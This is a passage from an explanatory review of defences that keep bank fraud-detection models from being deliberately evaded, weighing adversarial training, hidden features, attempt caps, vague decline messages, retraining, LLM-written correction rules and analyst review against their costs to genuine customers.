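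He and colleagues report that this beat other ways of generating extra frauds, and that online tests confirmed the benefit. But they measured how well detectors catch real fraud, and nobody then attacked the improved detectors, so it is unclear whether they are harder to evade deliberately. Extra synthetic frauds don't always help even with ordinary detection. Han and Wu report a negative result on IEEE-CIS for CTGAN, a neural network that generates table rows without modelling a fraudster's reactions.

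Rathnayake (2025) tested adversarial training and three other defences on card fraud data in a master's thesis, *Enhancing the Robustness of Credit Card Fraud Detection Systems Against Adversarial Attacks*. Each defence gave partial protection. The models were a random forest, a single decision tree, a logistic regression and a support vector machine, so the results don't cover boosted trees.

### Features that the fraudster can't edit or see

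Banks can also make evasion harder without changing how they train the model, for example by relying on features that a fraudster can't edit or see. Such features limited the attacks on FraudBench's neural network on IEEE-CIS and on the random forest in the FRAUD-RLA tests. No comparable test exists for boosted trees, but the reasoning applies to any model.

In the 2022 paper, Kireev and colleagues measured what it costs to discard every editable feature:

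| Data | Accuracy with all features | Accuracy without editable features |
|---|---|---|
| Twitter bots | 77.5% | 77.3% |
| IEEE-CIS | 75.5% | 68.5% |
| Home loans | 68.0% | 55.6% |

The IEEE-CIS test set had equal numbers of fraudulent and genuine payments. If the extra errors fell equally on both classes, the model would wrongly flag another 7 of every 100 genuine payments, too many for a bank to accept. A bank could raise the threshold for flagging a payment, but it would then miss more fraud. It also can't easily remove the transaction amount from the model's inputs, because Wu's model relied heavily on it.

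Keeping features secret costs nothing in blocked payments, but neither measure stops a fraudster from replacing the whole card history by switching cards.

### Limiting attempts and what a decline reveals

Melo and colleagues point out that an attacker can make only a limited number of attempts before the system flags and blocks them. This is a strong argument because most attacks need many queries, but none of the studies of boosted trees measures how an attack's success changes under a query limit that a bank might realistically use.

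A cap on attempts per card does little against a fraudster who changes cards after each decline. A cap per device would catch more of these fraudsters, but it could also block genuine customers, who also try another card when the first one fails. If one in 2,000 customers tried three cards in an hour on a given day, a bank with a million active customers that blocked them all would turn away 500 people that day.

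Revealing less when a payment is declined has been argued for as a defence but not tested. Hiding the fraud score prevents score-based attacks, but customers still have to learn whether a payment went through, and that is enough for a decision-based attack. A bank can at least give the same message for suspected fraud as for insufficient funds.

Vague decline messages may not slow the fraudster much. In the earlier example, where the fraudster uses ten payments to find the split at 200 euros, the model accepts three of them. If each of those three has a 10 percent chance of being declined for another reason, and the fraudster can't tell the difference, the search still gives the right answer 73 percent of the time. Vague messages block no extra payments, but they leave genuine customers unsure whether to try again or phone the bank. Declining payments at random would confuse attackers more,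 but if the model has a 1 percent false positive rate, randomly declining 1 percent of payments would roughly double the number of genuine payments refused.

### Retraining and correction rules

Frequent retraining should make a fraudster's knowledge of the detector go out of date. No one has measured whether this happens fast enough to stop an attack on boosted trees, but Qu and colleagues measured the harm retraining can do when the training data contains only approved payments. Their test payments came from a small group that eBay had approved regardless of score.

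Even one cautious extra round of boosting lowered precision by an average of 2.85 percentage points at the same recall. For a model with 50 percent precision, that means about 12 percent more false alarms per fraud caught. Full retraining lowered precision by 41.7 points. On a public dataset of bank account applications without this bias, full retraining slightly raised precision at equal recall but lowered recall at equal precision. To retrain often, a bank therefore needs some payments that its filters haven't selected, and it has to accept the fraud among them.

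Qu and colleagues add correction rules without changing the existing trees. Language models read a summary of the trees, suggest patterns of fraud that the classifier misses, and write rules based on features it underweights. Each rule that a payment meets adds the natural logarithm of the rule's lift to the payment's log-odds of fraud. For example, a rule adds 0.69 if the payments that meet it are twice as likely to be fraudulent as others in the same score range.

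In an offline test on an eBay production model, the rules raised precision by an average of 5.64 points at equal recall over seven months without updates, so they would have reduced false alarms. They might also catch a fraudster who had tuned a payment to evade the old trees, but Qu and colleagues didn't test that. Because a bank can switch the rules off at any time, they are a less risky response to a newly found weakness than retraining.

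*FraudFox* (Butler, Fan and Faloutsos, 2026) describes another way to adapt, which Amazon already uses. The system combines risk scores from several modules and adjusts as fraudsters change their behaviour. It then decides which orders to pass and which to send to investigators, within limits such as a maximum number of investigations. Butler and colleagues report significant performance gains in production, but this is evidence about changing fraud in general, not about a particular evasion algorithm.

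### Analyst review

Investigators mainly see payments that the model has already flagged, so a successful evasion rarely reaches them. When the model does flag an altered fraud, investigators may stop it, but the only production test has no figures on how often they did.

A fraudster can't avoid random review by lowering a payment's fraud score. If a bank reviews one in 1,000 accepted payments, a fraudster with 300 successful payments has a 26 percent chance of having at least one reviewed, and a fraudster with ten has a 1 percent chance. Because the reviews happen after payments have gone through, they block no genuine customers, but at that rate a million accepted payments would produce 1,000 reviews, nearly all for genuine purchases.
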